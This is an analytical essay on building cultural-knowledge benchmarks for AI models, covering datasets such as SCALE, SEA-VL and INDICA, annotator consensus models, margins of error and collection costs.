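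SCALE is a collection of cultural artifacts, such as garments, dishes and landmarks, from 29 countries. Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, describe how they built it at Google. It is raw material for benchmarks rather than a finished one, since the name of a garment comes with no question or gold answer. For clothing and accessories, one of its seven topics, the team worked as follows:

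1. A program searched Wikidata, a free database of facts linked to Wikipedia, for each country's clothing, costumes and accessories. It searched in English, the language in which Wikidata has the most material.
2. The team gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the resulting list for a country such as Germany and asked for 30 German items that were not on it. They added the answers to the list and asked again, for ten rounds in all, which produced up to 300 new candidates.
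3. They ranked the candidates by how popular each was in web searches. Three annotators from the country then said whether each item in the bottom 30% was part of their culture's clothing. One "yes" was enough to keep an item, and the other 70% of the list went in unchecked.
4. In nine countries, including Germany, the team paid local people to contribute items.
5. Translators put the names into English or the country's main language, taking care with words such as "kimono", which should stay "kimono" in English and not become "dress".

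A full list of 300 candidates would have 90 checked items and 210 unchecked ones. SeeGULL also used models to generate entries and people to check them, but its raters saw every candidate that the team kept.

### Errors that the check can and cannot catch

The popularity rule assumes that obscure items are the most likely to be wrong. This makes sense for invented garments, which few web pages would mention. But the rule doesn't help catch a real garment assigned to the wrong country. If Gemini had listed the kilt as German, the kilt's popularity would probably have put it in the unchecked part of the list.

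Stepanyan and colleagues acknowledge that the unchecked items may contain errors but don't estimate how many. Asking the same annotators about a small random sample of the popular items would have given an estimate. The fixed 30% also gives every country the same amount of checking, although a model probably makes more mistakes about Ethiopian clothing than about American clothing.

Accepting an item on one "yes" keeps customs that only part of a country knows, which was the team's reason for choosing the rule. The table compares it with the four-of-five threshold in CulturalBench and INDICA:

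| Chance that an annotator says yes | At least one of three | At least four of five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 49% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 88% | 19% |

A garment that a fifth of the population recognizes has about an even chance of getting into SCALE and almost no chance under the stricter rule. But SCALE's looser rule also lets in more false items. If each annotator wrongly accepts a false item 10% of the time, SCALE will keep 27% of the false items that people check.

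SCALE also uses only one language per country, with Hindi for India and English for Nigeria. An Indian garment with a Tamil name therefore appears under a Hindi or English one, and Nigerian clothing has no entries in Yoruba, Igbo or Hausa. Stepanyan and colleagues call this a simplification that fails to capture the diversity of multilingual countries.

### What local contributors added

Landmarks and historical events made up about 90% of the collected data, so the team asked local people about three topics that databases cover poorly: clothing, cuisine, and holidays and festivals. This added about 200 new items per topic.

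The article is unclear about whether that means 200 in each country or 200 across all nine. The first would be about 5,400 items and the second 600, with only about 22 garments per country. Either way, the automatic steps left a gap, because these items were missing from both Wikidata and the model's suggestions. The full size of the gap is unknown, since the number of new items depends partly on how many people the team asked and for how long.

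The team chose topics that databases cover poorly, but it chose countries to represent different regions and language families: Brazil, Germany, Ghana, Japan, India, Indonesia, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The list would probably have been different if the aim had been to fill the largest gaps, since several of these countries are among the best documented in the world, while Ethiopia, Morocco, Nigeria and Armenia got no community collection.

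### Using the list to test models

To demonstrate a use of SCALE, Stepanyan and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o vague requests that named no country. The clothing requests included one for information about dresses from around the world and one for accessories to suit a minimalist style. The researchers then measured how often the responses mentioned artifacts from each country. Averaged over the seven topics, 63% of Gemini's responses and 53% of GPT-4o's mentioned an artifact from the United States, while 3% and 5% mentioned one from Nigeria.

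The more detailed scores look unreliable. Gemini scored 0 for Japanese clothing, although the kimono is an obvious example to include when describing dresses around the world. It also scored 0 for France when asked for beautiful and culturally significant landmarks. GPT-4o's published scores for clothing and historical events are identical for all 29 countries, which is almost certainly a copying error.

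The American lead is probably real, since it is large and appears in both models and across several topics. But a zero for one country and topic could easily come from an error in matching responses to the list.

### Expert judgment before the questions exist

People can also help earlier, by deciding which sources a program may use. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (Karmim, Pino and colleagues, 2026) describes LatamQA, a set of more than 23,000 multiple-choice questions about 20 Latin American countries. The researchers started from Wikipedia categories such as "Culture of Chile", and a sociologist removed irrelevant subcategories, such as lists of a school's former students. The researchers then labeled 500 articles by hand and trained a classifier to pick out the culturally relevant ones. A language model wrote the questions, answers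 and wrong options.

One expert decision about a category can affect thousands of questions, but flaws in single questions are easier to miss. One of the published examples asks for the origin of the dance music *cumbia* "according to the article", though the test gives the model no article. Screening also cannot add customs that the source documents leave out, a limit shared by CARTE's questions about French regions.

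### Three ways to collect images of Southeast Asia

SEA-VL is a dataset of captioned images for training and testing models that handle both images and text. For this dataset, Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (2025) compared human and automatic collection directly in *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?*, trying three methods for 11 Southeast Asian countries.

For the crowdsourced images, people submitted their own photographs with captions in English and their native language, and at least two other people checked each image. For the second method, the team filtered images that earlier projects had gathered from the web and used a model to caption them. For the third, they used four image generators to make pictures of local food, landmarks and traditions.

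| | Crowdsourcing | Filtering web images | Generating images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 85 days | 4 days | not reported |
| Relevant before selection | 89.7% | under 0.2% | 9–22% |
| Relevant after selection | 100% | 85–90% | none kept |
| Caption accuracy, from 1 to 3 | 2.94 | 2.42 | none kept |

The article's discussion compares at least 89% relevance for crowdsourcing with at least 85% for filtering. These close figures are not directly comparable, because the 89% covers everything people submitted, before human checks, while the 85% covers only what remained after filtering. All the photographs accepted after the human checks were relevant.

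The four days also exclude some of the work that filtering required. The filter needed reference images that people had collected for earlier benchmarks, and the team needed human judgments to set it up. Even so, filtering produced more than 150 times as many images in about a twentieth of the time, and another run would take little work.

Models generated such poor captions in local languages that the team captioned the web images only in English. The crowdsourced photographs are therefore the only part of SEA-VL with captions in contributors' own languages.

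The image generators drew very similar noodle soups for *pho*, *khao poon*, *mee goreng* and *mi krop*, though *mee goreng* is stir-fried and *mi krop* is crisp. Some of the images looked like Western pasta. On a scale from 1 to 3, the best generator scored 1.42 for the accuracy of its food images, while real photographs scored close to 3. All four generators date from early 2025 or before, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

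### Checking the totals

Cahyawijaya and colleagues give totals for different stages. They ran the filter on about 1.28 billion images from two web collections, LAION and COYO, and kept 1.72 million. Removing duplicates left 1.27 million. Adding the roughly 8,000 accepted photographs gives the published total of 1.28 million.

An earlier version of the article put the number of web images at about 495,000. The published version still says in one place that the filter kept 0.04% of images, which fits the old number. With the new number, the share would be about 0.1%.

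The published total also includes every image that passed the filter, whether or not it is culturally relevant. An 85% relevance rate would leave about 1.1 million relevant images. That figure is an extrapolation, because the people who judged relevance saw samples from COYO and two smaller collections but none from LAION.

Removing duplicates may also have discarded useful images. The team tested the software on the 50 pairs it rated most alike, and fewer than half were real duplicates. They used it anyway because it was more than five times as fast as the most accurate alternative. If its error rate was similar on the full set, many of the 450,000 images it removed were not duplicates. Images of similar-looking dishes or fabrics would be especially likely to be removed by mistake.

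### Why 85% relevance is not 85% coverage

Relevance is the share of collected images that show something from Southeast Asian culture, while coverage is the share of that culture that appears in the images. For example, a million photographs of one temple would all be relevant but would cover almost none of the culture.

The filter works by similarity. Software turns each image into a list of numbers and compares it with the reference images:

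**keep an image if its average similarity to all the reference images is at least 0.545**

The reference images came from two earlier benchmarks, SEA-VQA and the Southeast Asian part of CVQA. SEA-VQA has 488 images of landmarks and traditions. According to the article's summary, neither benchmark covers Myanmar, Brunei or Timor-Leste, so an image from one of those countries could pass only if it looked enough like reference images from other countries.

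Averaging makes the filter favor typical scenes even more. It can reject a photograph of a distinctive custom even when the reference set includes that custom. Suppose ten of 1,000 reference images show a particular ritual. A new photograph of that ritual might have a similarity of 0.9 to those ten and 0.5 to the other 990. Its average would be 0.504, so the filter would reject it, while a market scene with a similarity of 0.56 to every reference image would pass.

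The article's figures suggest that the filter missed roughly 1.1 million relevant images. If 0.2% of the 1.28 billion web images were relevant, there were about 2.6 million to find. The filter kept 1.72 million images, of which about 1.5 million were relevant. Since 0.2% is an upper limit, the true number missed may be smaller. But the missing images are unlikely to be a random selection, and a custom that nobody has photographed and put online can't appear at all.

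Crowdsourcing could fill some of these gaps, but only where there are contributors. These are some of the countries in the set of 8,018 accepted photographs, as listed in the earlier version:

| Country | Photographs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 3,242 | 40.4% |
| Singapore | 1,542 | 19.2% |
| Cambodia | 208 | 2.6% |
| Laos | 157 | 2.0% |
| Timor-Leste | 12 | 0.1% |

Indonesia is by far the largest country in Southeast Asia, while Singapore has less than 1% of the region's people. SEA-VL contributors earned points toward co-authorship, and the team adjusted the points to attract people from countries where they expected few volunteers, but this evidently wasn't enough. Cahyawijaya and colleagues suggest having representatives in each country who could travel to rural areas, but this would need much more money and labor.

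They advise using filtered web images for large training sets and crowdsourced images for difficult tests. Cahyawijaya, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, partly followed this advice in *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model*. They trained models on SEA-VL and other data, and had native speakers write about 1,100 test questions in nine languages for images from the region.

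After adaptation, one model, Gemma 3, improved from 41.0% to 61.7% on SEA-VQA and from 67.8% to 69.5% on the Southeast Asian part of CVQA. SEA-VL's filter had used images from both benchmarks as references. Some training images were therefore selected because they resembled the test images, so the gains may not carry over to less familiar subjects.

MTEB's *SEA VL Crawling T2I* uses 2,048 of the filtered web images to test how well software matches pictures with captions. Models wrote those captions, so the test partly measures agreement with another model's description of a culture. The crowdsourced photographs would make a better independent test.

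### Which items need raters from several cultures

SCALE's team used search popularity to decide what people should check. Another approach is to predict where people from different cultures would disagree. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) studied this in datasets where people rated content as safe or harmful. They screened 1,062 records and found only eight datasets with both demographic and geographic information about the raters.

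They sorted raters into four groups by their country's position on the Inglehart-Welzel map, whose two axes run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. An item counts as culturally sensitive if exactly one group would probably call it unsafe. If the dataset had no raters from that group, the item would wrongly pass as safe.

To find such items, the researchers used each group's votes to estimate H, the probability that most people in that group would call the item unsafe. They then calculated:

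**score for a group = its own H × (1 − H) for every other group**

One comment attacked the Roman Catholic Church as disgusting. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries called the comment harmful, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did. H is 0.002 for the first group and 0.984 for the second, so the second group's score is 0.98. An item counts as culturally sensitive if it has any score above 0.5.

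By this definition, between 10.9% and 13.9% of items were sensitive in the four datasets with the most usable items. With a cutoff of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the overall share fell to about 3%. The lower cutoff counts some items as sensitive by chance. For example, two "unsafe" votes out of three in one group and none out of three in another give a score of 0.64. If every rater in both groups had the same 20% chance of voting "unsafe", two groups of three would still produce a sensitive item about 11% of the time. Most items in these datasets had far more than six raters, which makes such chance results rarer, but 10% is still a rough figure.

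The evidence that culture matters at all is stronger. In six of the eight datasets, a rater's cultural zone helped predict ratings even after accounting for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. Including cultural zone reduced the unexplained variation between raters by a modest 4.6% on average.

Saakyan and colleagues then tested whether four small models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, could take over some of the work by predicting each group's verdict. On the dataset that covered all four groups, the models did not consistently beat a rule that always answered "unsafe". The researchers concluded that models should not replace human raters from different cultures. Larger models might do better, but testing them would also require human ratings.

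Models were more useful for choosing which items to send to people. The better of two trained models reached an F1 score of 0.72 at separating sensitive items from those every group considered safe. F1 combines the share of sensitive items a model finds with the share of its selections that are correct. Half of the items were sensitive, so selecting everything would have scored 0.67, only slightly less.

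Even a weak selector can save work when sensitive items are rare. Suppose 10% of items are sensitive, and the selector finds 72% of them but also wrongly selects 28% of the others. People would review about 32% of the dataset and see 72% of the sensitive items, compared with about 32% if they reviewed the same number of items at random. The remaining 28% of sensitive items would get no extra review. The selector also has to learn from items that people in several cultures have already rated, so a team can't start this way with a new kind of material.

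## What a fixed budget buys: costs, informants and margins of error

Software can reduce the human work in a benchmark, but a team that relies on people's answers still has to decide how to spread them. INDICA collected 15,275 answers in five regions of India. Almost the same number would cover 50 countries:

| Design | Cultures | People per culture | Questions per culture | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
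| Deep | 5 | 5 | 611 | 15,275 |
| Broad | 50 | 5 | 61 | 15,250 |

### Five cultures or fifty

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions its makers could have asked about a culture. Suppose a model would answer a share p of all those questions correctly. Its score on a random sample of Q questions will typically differ from p by the standard error:

**standard error of one culture's score = √(p(1 − p)/Q)**

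The margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, and about 95% of samples give a score within that distance of p. For a model that gets 60% right, the margin is about ±4 points with 611 questions and ±12 points with 61. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so asking ten times as many only cuts it to about a third.

A developer may care more about the model's average across all the world's cultures. The error in that average depends on which cultures the team picked as well as which questions:

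**standard error of the average = √(σ²/C + p(1 − p)/(CQ))**

C is the number of cultures, and σ is the standard deviation of the model's true scores across cultures. If σ is 15 points, the two designs compare as follows:

| | Deep | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of error for one culture | ±3.9 points | ±12.3 points |
| Standard error of the worldwide average | 6.8 points | 2.3 points |

The deep design measures each culture about three times as precisely as the broad design, but its estimate of the worldwide average is only about a third as precise. Even with unlimited questions, the standard error of that average would fall only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because nearly all of it comes from having just five cultures.

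How much breadth helps depends on σ, which varies between tests. Myung and colleagues found average scores from 12% to 79% on BLEnD's short-answer questions, which suggests a σ of around 20 points. But in INDICA, models' half-credit scores were between 49% and 54% in every region. If σ were only 2 points, the standard error of the average would be 1.3 points for the deep design and 0.9 for the broad one, so breadth would improve precision only a little.

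The second formula also assumes that the team draws its cultures at random, but teams usually choose places where they can recruit people. *CulturalBench* started from a list based partly on population and numbers of native speakers, then kept only places with at least ten active annotators on Prolific. Places with few online workers probably have less online text for models to learn from, so leaving them out is likely to make the average score too high. Adding more countries from Prolific would shrink the standard error without removing this bias.

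The same assumption fails for INDICA, but here that makes the average more precise. Its five regions are meant to cover all of India, so an average for India has no error from the choice of regions. With 611 separate questions in each region, that average would have a margin of only ±1.7 points. The places a deep benchmark leaves out matter to its precision only when someone wants to draw conclusions about them.

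The formula's other assumption is that each culture has its own questions, as in CulturalBench. INDICA and BLEnD ask the same questions everywhere. A question that is hard in one culture is often hard in others, so an unlucky selection pushes every score in the same direction and doesn't average out. If r is the correlation between a model's success on a question in one culture and its success on the same question in another, the second term under the square root grows by a factor of 1 + (C − 1)r:

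| Correlation between cultures (r) | Standard error of the average, deep | Standard error of the average, broad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as with separate questions) | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| 0.3 | 6.8 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 6.6 |

With only 61 shared questions, the broad design could lose most of its advantage. Sharing questions does make comparisons between countries more precise, because some of the error from which questions happen to be selected cancels out. If r is 0.3, the margin of error for the difference between two countries would be ±17 points with separate questions and ±15 with shared ones.

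Both designs would also lose questions on which people disagree. INDICA ended up with 276 to 354 gold answers per region, so the margin of error for one region is ±5 to ±6 points. If the broad design kept the same proportion of its questions, each country would have about 33 questions and a margin of ±17 points.

### Margins in published benchmarks

Chang and Arnett selected 100 local items for each language in Global PIQA. A model that scores 90% on one language's items has a margin of error of ±6 points. Because each item has only two options, this becomes ±12 points on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 100. The average over all 136 varieties has a margin of about ±0.5 points when it is used only to describe those varieties.

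*CulturALL* has 2,610 items for 51 countries and regions, an average of about 51 each. At the best model's score of 44%, a region with 51 items has a margin of error of ±14 points. The items are unevenly distributed, so regions with fewer items have wider margins. The 14 languages average 186 items each, which gives a margin of about ±7 points.

In CulturalBench, the margin of error for a model that answers 60% of questions correctly ranges from ±23 points for the country with the fewest questions to ±13 for the one with the most. Combining countries into 14 world regions narrows the margins, but not always enough to show whether a model does better on some regions than others. On the Easy version, OpenAI's o1 scored from 82.9% on Oceania to 93.9% on northern Europe, and its 14 regional scores have a standard deviation of 3.0 points. If o1 were equally good on every region, the choice of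 questions alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. These scores are therefore no evidence that o1 knows some regions better than others.

The 20-point gap between North America and the Middle East on the Hard version is harder to attribute to chance, because its margin of error is at most about ±15 points.

A team needs about 370 usable questions to measure a model's score for one country to within 5 points, if the model answers 60% correctly. With five people answering each question, covering 50 countries would take about 92,000 answers, six times as many as INDICA collected.

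Comparing two models on the same items takes fewer questions, because only the items that exactly one model gets right affect the result. Even so, 100 items are often too few to tell similar models apart. Suppose only the first model is right on nine of them, and only the second is right on three. The gap is 6 points, but equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 15% of the time.

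These margins account only for chance in which questions a team asked. They don't account for wrong gold answers, which lower the score of a model that knows the custom.

### How many people should answer each question

Neither formula includes the number of people who answer each question, so neither shows the harm in asking only one. With one respondent per question, INDICA's budget would cover 3,055 questions per region, with a margin of ±1.7 points, but every respondent's mistakes and personal habits would become gold answers. If 15% of the gold answers were wrong, a model with perfect knowledge would score only about 85%, however many questions there were.

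Anthropologists have long had this problem, since they often know neither the right answers nor which informants to rely on. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, proposed a way to estimate both from how often informants agree. The University of Manchester's *What is Cultural Consensus Analysis?* compares this to losing the answer key to a test and recovering it from the answers of the people who know most. The cultural consensus model has three assumptions:

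1. **Common truth.** Each question has one correct answer, which is the same for all the informants.
2. **Independence.** Informants answer separately, so they agree more often than chance only because they know the same correct answers.
3. **Equal difficulty.** Each informant has the same chance of knowing the answer to every question. This chance is the informant's competence, D.

Informants who don't know an answer guess among the L options, so:

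**chance of a correct answer = D + (1 − D)/L**

An informant with a competence of 0.7 would answer 76% of five-option questions correctly, including 6% by guessing. Two informants, A and B, give the same answer if both know it or if guessing happens to produce a match:

**chance of a match = D_A × D_B + (1 − D_A × D_B)/L**

A researcher can count the matches and solve for D_A × D_B. Separating the individual competences takes at least three informants, who form three pairs. Suppose A and B match on 86% of true-or-false questions, A and C on 72.5%, and B and C on 70%. The three products are then 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.81, which is A's competence squared. A's competence is therefore 0.9, which makes B's 0.8 and C's 0.5. With more informants there are more pairs than unknowns, and software finds the values that fit best.

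The model then calculates the most probable answer to each question, giving more weight to more competent informants. In one example, four students had estimated competences of 0.91, 0.77, 0.37 and 0.13. When the best student disagreed with the other three, the two answers were almost equally likely.

Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The competences estimated from agreement correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the real answer key, and the method recovered 39 of the 40 answers. It failed on a false statement about the star of the film *Spartacus* that most of the students believed. With only the four students from the example, it recovered 37 answers.

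They also calculated how many informants a researcher needs. These are the minimum numbers for settling 95% of true-or-false questions at three levels of confidence:

| Average competence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 9 | 10 |

Romney and colleagues suggest, as a rough guide, that eight informants with a competence of 0.8 are enough even for 99.9% confidence. By this standard, the five people per question in INDICA, BLEnD and CulturalBench are nearly enough for subjects that people know well, but too few for subjects that many are unsure about.

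Under the model, when at least four of five informants with a competence of 0.7 agree, their answer is more than 99% likely to be right. But at least four will agree on the right answer for only 84% of questions. At a competence of 0.5, that share falls to 63%.

Open-ended questions should need fewer informants, because people who are guessing rarely give the same wrong answer. When Romney and colleagues repeated their general knowledge test with fill-in-the-blank questions, one was about as reliable as five true-or-false questions.

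The model could make existing data more useful at little cost. The same five people answered all 611 INDICA questions for East India, so Madhusudan and colleagues could estimate each person's competence and check whether one careless respondent explains the region's low rate of consensus. This would be harder with BLEnD's British data, because the questions were divided among so many people that many pairs of respondents may have answered few of the same ones.

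Five people are far too few to estimate how common a custom is. If 60% of a population follows a custom, a random sample of five estimates that share with a margin of error of roughly ±43 percentage points, compared with ±10 for a sample of 100.

### When a group holds two answers

The consensus model treats disagreement as a lack of knowledge, so it's unsuitable for a group with two established customs. Romney and colleagues provide a partial check. If everyone shares one answer key, a single factor, competence, should explain most of the pattern of matches between informants' answers. This factor should be several times as large as the next, and every informant should have a positive value on it.

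They applied the check to interviews from a town in Guatemala, where 24 informants had said which of 27 diseases were contagious. The first factor accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%. The average competence was 0.82, and the model classified every disease with more than 99.99% confidence.

When 23 people said which diseases needed hot or cold remedies, the first two factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative values. Romney and colleagues considered whether there were two separate cultures, but even the 12 people with positive values did not share an answer key. They concluded that the informants had no coherent shared beliefs about the remedies.

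Data that reflect two rival customs can pass the check if the customs affect only a few questions. Suppose six people from northern China and four from the south answer 100 true-or-false questions. They all agree on 90, but the two groups give opposite answers to the other ten, including whether tofu pudding is usually salty. The first factor would be about nine times as large as the second, so the data would pass. The model would then select the northern answer to all ten questions with more than 99.9% confidence, and would give the southerners lower competence scores. With four northerners and six southerners, it would select the southern answers instead.

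The check would work if the groups disagreed on half the questions, because there would then be two large factors. To find smaller disagreements, the team has to record each informant's region, religion or other relevant group and look for splits on individual questions. Romney and colleagues advise against relying too much on the model's answer to any one question. Looking for splits also requires enough people in each group. If nine informants are enough for a uniform culture, about 18 are needed for a culture with two suspected groups.

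### What the answers cost

INDICA's 25 respondents earned $8 an hour and, judging by how long the forms took, worked roughly 340 to 1,150 hours between them. Madhusudan and colleagues don't give a total cost, but these figures imply $2,700 to $9,200, or 18 to 60 cents per answer, before Prolific's fees.

The table sets this beside what is known about the cost of other benchmarks. A dash marks a missing figure.

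| Benchmark | People | Pay | Hours | Items per culture | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INDICA | 25 respondents | $2,700–$9,200 | 340–1,150 | 276–354 | Editing questions, checking AI judgments |
| SPICE | 655 respondents | about $8,000 | up to 330 | about 2,000 | Regional coordination, cleaning |
| SeeGULL | 89 raters | $23,100 | — | about 44 | Filtering candidates |
| CulturalBench | 5 checkers per place, plus writers | Prolific's recommended rates | — | 17–59 | Screening 3,600 questions |
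| BLEnD | 5 respondents per question | — | — | 500 | Translation into 12 languages, local review |
| CulturALL | 15 volunteers | none | — | about 51 | Reviewing one another's items |
| Global PIQA | over 350 contributors | co-authorship | — | 100 | Correcting translations |

The dollar totals cover only payments to respondents and raters, not the researchers' time or the cost of future updates. *CulturalBench* states that its pay followed Prolific's guidance and exceeded local wage requirements, but that isn't enough to calculate the cost per question.

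Rates of pay also affect the comparison. SPICE paid its Indian students the equivalent of at least $24 an hour, three times INDICA's rate. At SPICE's rate, INDICA would have cost between $8,000 and $28,000. A benchmark that took a great deal of its respondents' time can therefore still look cheap if it paid them a low rate.

Work without a recorded cost can take many hours. Two of INDICA's researchers each reviewed more than 4,800 of GPT-4o's judgments about whether answers matched. They overruled 7.6% of the judgments about people within a region and 28.9% of those about pairs of regions, so the review was necessary. At a minute per judgment, it would have taken about 160 hours in total.

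A broad design would require many more comparisons, since 50 countries form 1,225 pairs while five regions form 10. Comparing every pair on every question would take up to 74,725 judgments in the broad design and up to 6,110 in the deep one.

Translation adds work with every new language. Global PIQA's contributors reviewed machine translations of their items into English for 126 language varieties and changed 48.7% of the translations. If each of the 350 contributors spent only ten hours on the project, their unpaid work came to 3,500 hours, about three times the highest estimate for INDICA's respondents.

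The 5-against-50 comparison assumed that only answers cost money. Including the fixed costs of each culture changes the budget:

**total cost = cultures × (fixed cost per culture + questions × informants × cost per answer)**

Suppose each answer costs 40 cents, and recruitment, translation and review add $1,000 per culture. The deep design would cost about $11,000 and the broad one about $56,000. For $11,000, a team could ask 61 questions in each of only about ten countries. The standard error of the worldwide average would then be about 5 points, compared with 6.8 for the deep design, so the broad design would lose most of its advantage.

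The $1,000 is an example, but the point holds for any fixed cost. Breadth is better value when existing surveys, volunteers or a common language make adding a culture cheaper.

Updates add to the cost too. INDICA's answers date from October and November 2025, and Madhusudan and colleagues describe them as a snapshot. Every few years, a team could repeat a random tenth of the questions, which would cost roughly a tenth as much in respondents' pay as repeating them all. If 10% of the answers had changed, the team could estimate that share from 61 questions with a margin of about ±8 percentage points. The team should ask the original respondents where possible, because five new people could give different answers even if no custom had changed.

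## What broad and deep benchmarks can and cannot show

A score with a narrow margin of error can still be poor evidence for the conclusion someone draws from it. The *validity* of a score is the degree to which it supports that conclusion. Suppose a model answers 90% of a benchmark's questions about South Korea correctly and 60% of its questions about Ethiopia. A developer might conclude that the model knows Korean culture, that it serves Ethiopians worse than Koreans, or that it would write a suitable email to a Korean manager. Each conclusion needs different evidence:

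| Conclusion | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model knows this culture | Questions about many aspects of life, with answers from varied members of the culture |
| It serves this culture worse than that one | Comparable tasks in both cultures, and a link between the scores and how useful people find the model |
| It behaves appropriately here | Realistic situations, with people from that setting judging what the model does |

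### Four views of culture and six faults

AlKhamissi and colleagues sorted benchmarks by whether they treat culture as knowledge, preference, dynamics (something people perform in a particular situation) or bias. Only the knowledge view directly concerns whether a model knows a culture. It resembles the lists of traits that early anthropologists compiled, an approach that Franz Boas argued against in 1911. The preference view is common in cross-cultural psychology and makes populations easy to compare, but a model can share a country's average opinions without knowing its customs or how to be polite there. The dynamics view comes closest to testing whether a model behaves appropriately. Bias tests can show whether a model repeats stereotypes, which is one kind of inappropriate behavior.

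A benchmark can fit more than one view. AlKhamissi and colleagues place BLEnD under both knowledge and dynamics, although a question about popular street food is much more a test of recall than of conduct.

They also found six recurring faults in how researchers build these benchmarks. They describe their sample as 20 benchmarks, but their table lists 21. The counts in the table below are totals of the marks in theirs, and the last column covers whether greater depth would help.

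| Fault | Benchmarks, out of 21 | Would depth help? |
|---|---|---|
| Material reflects the users of online platforms, who are disproportionately Western, male and urban | 20 | Only with recruitment outside those platforms |
| A few annotators speak for a whole group | 16 | No, unless more people take part |
| Survey scales or yes-or-no answers replace moral reasoning | 7 | Only with open answers |
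| Countries stand in for cultures | 6 | Yes, if the benchmark divides the country |
| Makers assume that members of a culture agree | 6 | Only if the makers record disagreement |
| Questions lack context | 4 | Only with fuller situations |

Breadth most directly encourages two faults, using countries as units and relying on survey scales, because both make it easy to add places. Deep benchmarks can have all the other faults. For example, INDICA recruited its respondents online and took each region's gold answers from five people, and nine students wrote the Portuguese test.

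The counts depend on judgment, and some are probably too low. CulturalBench groups its questions mostly by country and keeps only those on which at least four of five people agree, but AlKhamissi and colleagues didn't mark it for national categories or assumed consensus. They also didn't mark NormAd's 75 countries as national categories. In the text, they criticize BBQ and CASA for lacking context and LLM-GLOBE for relying on a few annotators, but they didn't mark these problems in the table. Adding all of these marks would raise the count for national categories from 6 to 8, for annotators from 16 to 17, for consensus from 6 to 7 and for context from 4 to 6.

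The critique also doesn't measure how much any fault changes a score. Treating a country as one culture is a serious problem for tests of values, because most variation in values lies within countries, but it hardly matters for a question about the national currency.

AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers keep several accepted answers where people disagree, record the annotators' reasons, and revisit questions as views change. BLEnD's published vote counts are a simple version of this. Collecting reasons and revisiting questions would use money that could otherwise pay for more cultures or questions.

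### "The model knows this culture"

If a benchmark's questions about Korea mostly cover food and holidays, a score of 90% on them is weak evidence that a model knows how Koreans handle debts or arguments with in-laws. A deep benchmark can cover more of life, but only the parts its writers think to ask about.

Many datasets draw on what people write online about cultures. Zhou and colleagues argue that this method can collect only stereotypes. Their argument starts with habits that point to a group. Many people in the American Midwest call a fizzy drink "pop", while other Americans call it "soda", so someone who asks for a pop may well be a Midwesterner. Other people notice the habit and comment on it, and "Midwesterners say pop" becomes shared knowledge. A program that searches for statements about the Midwest will find these comments, so it collects what the writers believe about Midwesterners,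 and only indirectly how Midwesterners talk.

A dataset built from what people say about a culture leaves out any habit that nobody remarks on, which may include most of what insiders take for granted. It can also include beliefs that persist after the facts behind them have changed. People still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers as unpretentious and fond of sports, an image that grew out of the city's industrial, immigrant working class, though many residents now work in health care or universities.

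Zhou and colleagues take the term "stereotype" from the linguist William Labov, who used it for forms of speech that people consciously talk about. A stereotype in this sense can be true and harmless, and they accept that the mined datasets are still useful. Their argument is therefore a reason to check mined statements, but it doesn't show that most of them are false.

It also applies only to text *about* a culture. A shopping list or a complaint to a landlord can reveal a custom without commenting on it. A researcher who counts how often people in Ohio write "pop" is studying the habit itself.

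The argument also applies to some answers collected from informants. To answer BLEnD's question about a common snack for preschool children, respondents have to generalize about their country, so their answers are also beliefs about a group. Researchers could instead ask parents what their own children ate yesterday. Asking informants does help with omissions, because people can answer questions about things they would never think to post online.

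In Eriksson and colleagues' study, predictions were weaker for talking than for kissing, which may be indirect evidence of such omissions. To test this directly, researchers could take a random sample of mined statements and ask people in each group whether they do what each one describes.

A model can also answer accurately with a narrow range of knowledge. Oh and colleagues point out that models in the BLEnD study repeatedly answered with *seblak*, a local dish, when asked about West Java. A model could get a question about spicy snacks right this way and know little else about the region's food.

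Knowing a culture includes knowing what its members disagree about. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) tested models for this knowledge by applying cultural consensus theory to World Values Survey answers from 10 countries in 12 subject areas. The models often misrepresented how much people agree. Sometimes their answers formed no coherent consensus, and sometimes they showed far more agreement than the human answers did.

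Their method estimates each respondent's competence from the main pattern of agreement, but ignores whether the respondent's value is positive or negative. Someone who consistently opposed the majority could therefore score high, so the method needs the check for negative values that Romney and colleagues recommended. Even so, it tests something that a benchmark with one gold answer per question can't.

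### "It serves this culture worse than that one"

The best argument for broad benchmarks with shared questions is that comparing two cultures requires common items, or some other way to make the difficulty equal. The country is also the right unit for some of those questions. Japan uses one currency throughout, and much of a country's law and schooling is national too, at least where regional governments have little power. When an image generator draws money, an example from Zhou and colleagues, the country matters more than the village. AlKhamissi and colleagues also accept the nation as one useful layer among several, including for regulation.

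However, a model can know facts about people without being useful to them. Oh and colleagues note that millions of people need help polishing their English because it isn't their first language, but mainstream tests seldom cover this task. Summarizing long news articles may matter less where news reports are already short. A fair comparison requires the same tasks everywhere, but the tasks researchers choose may suit some cultures' needs better than others'.

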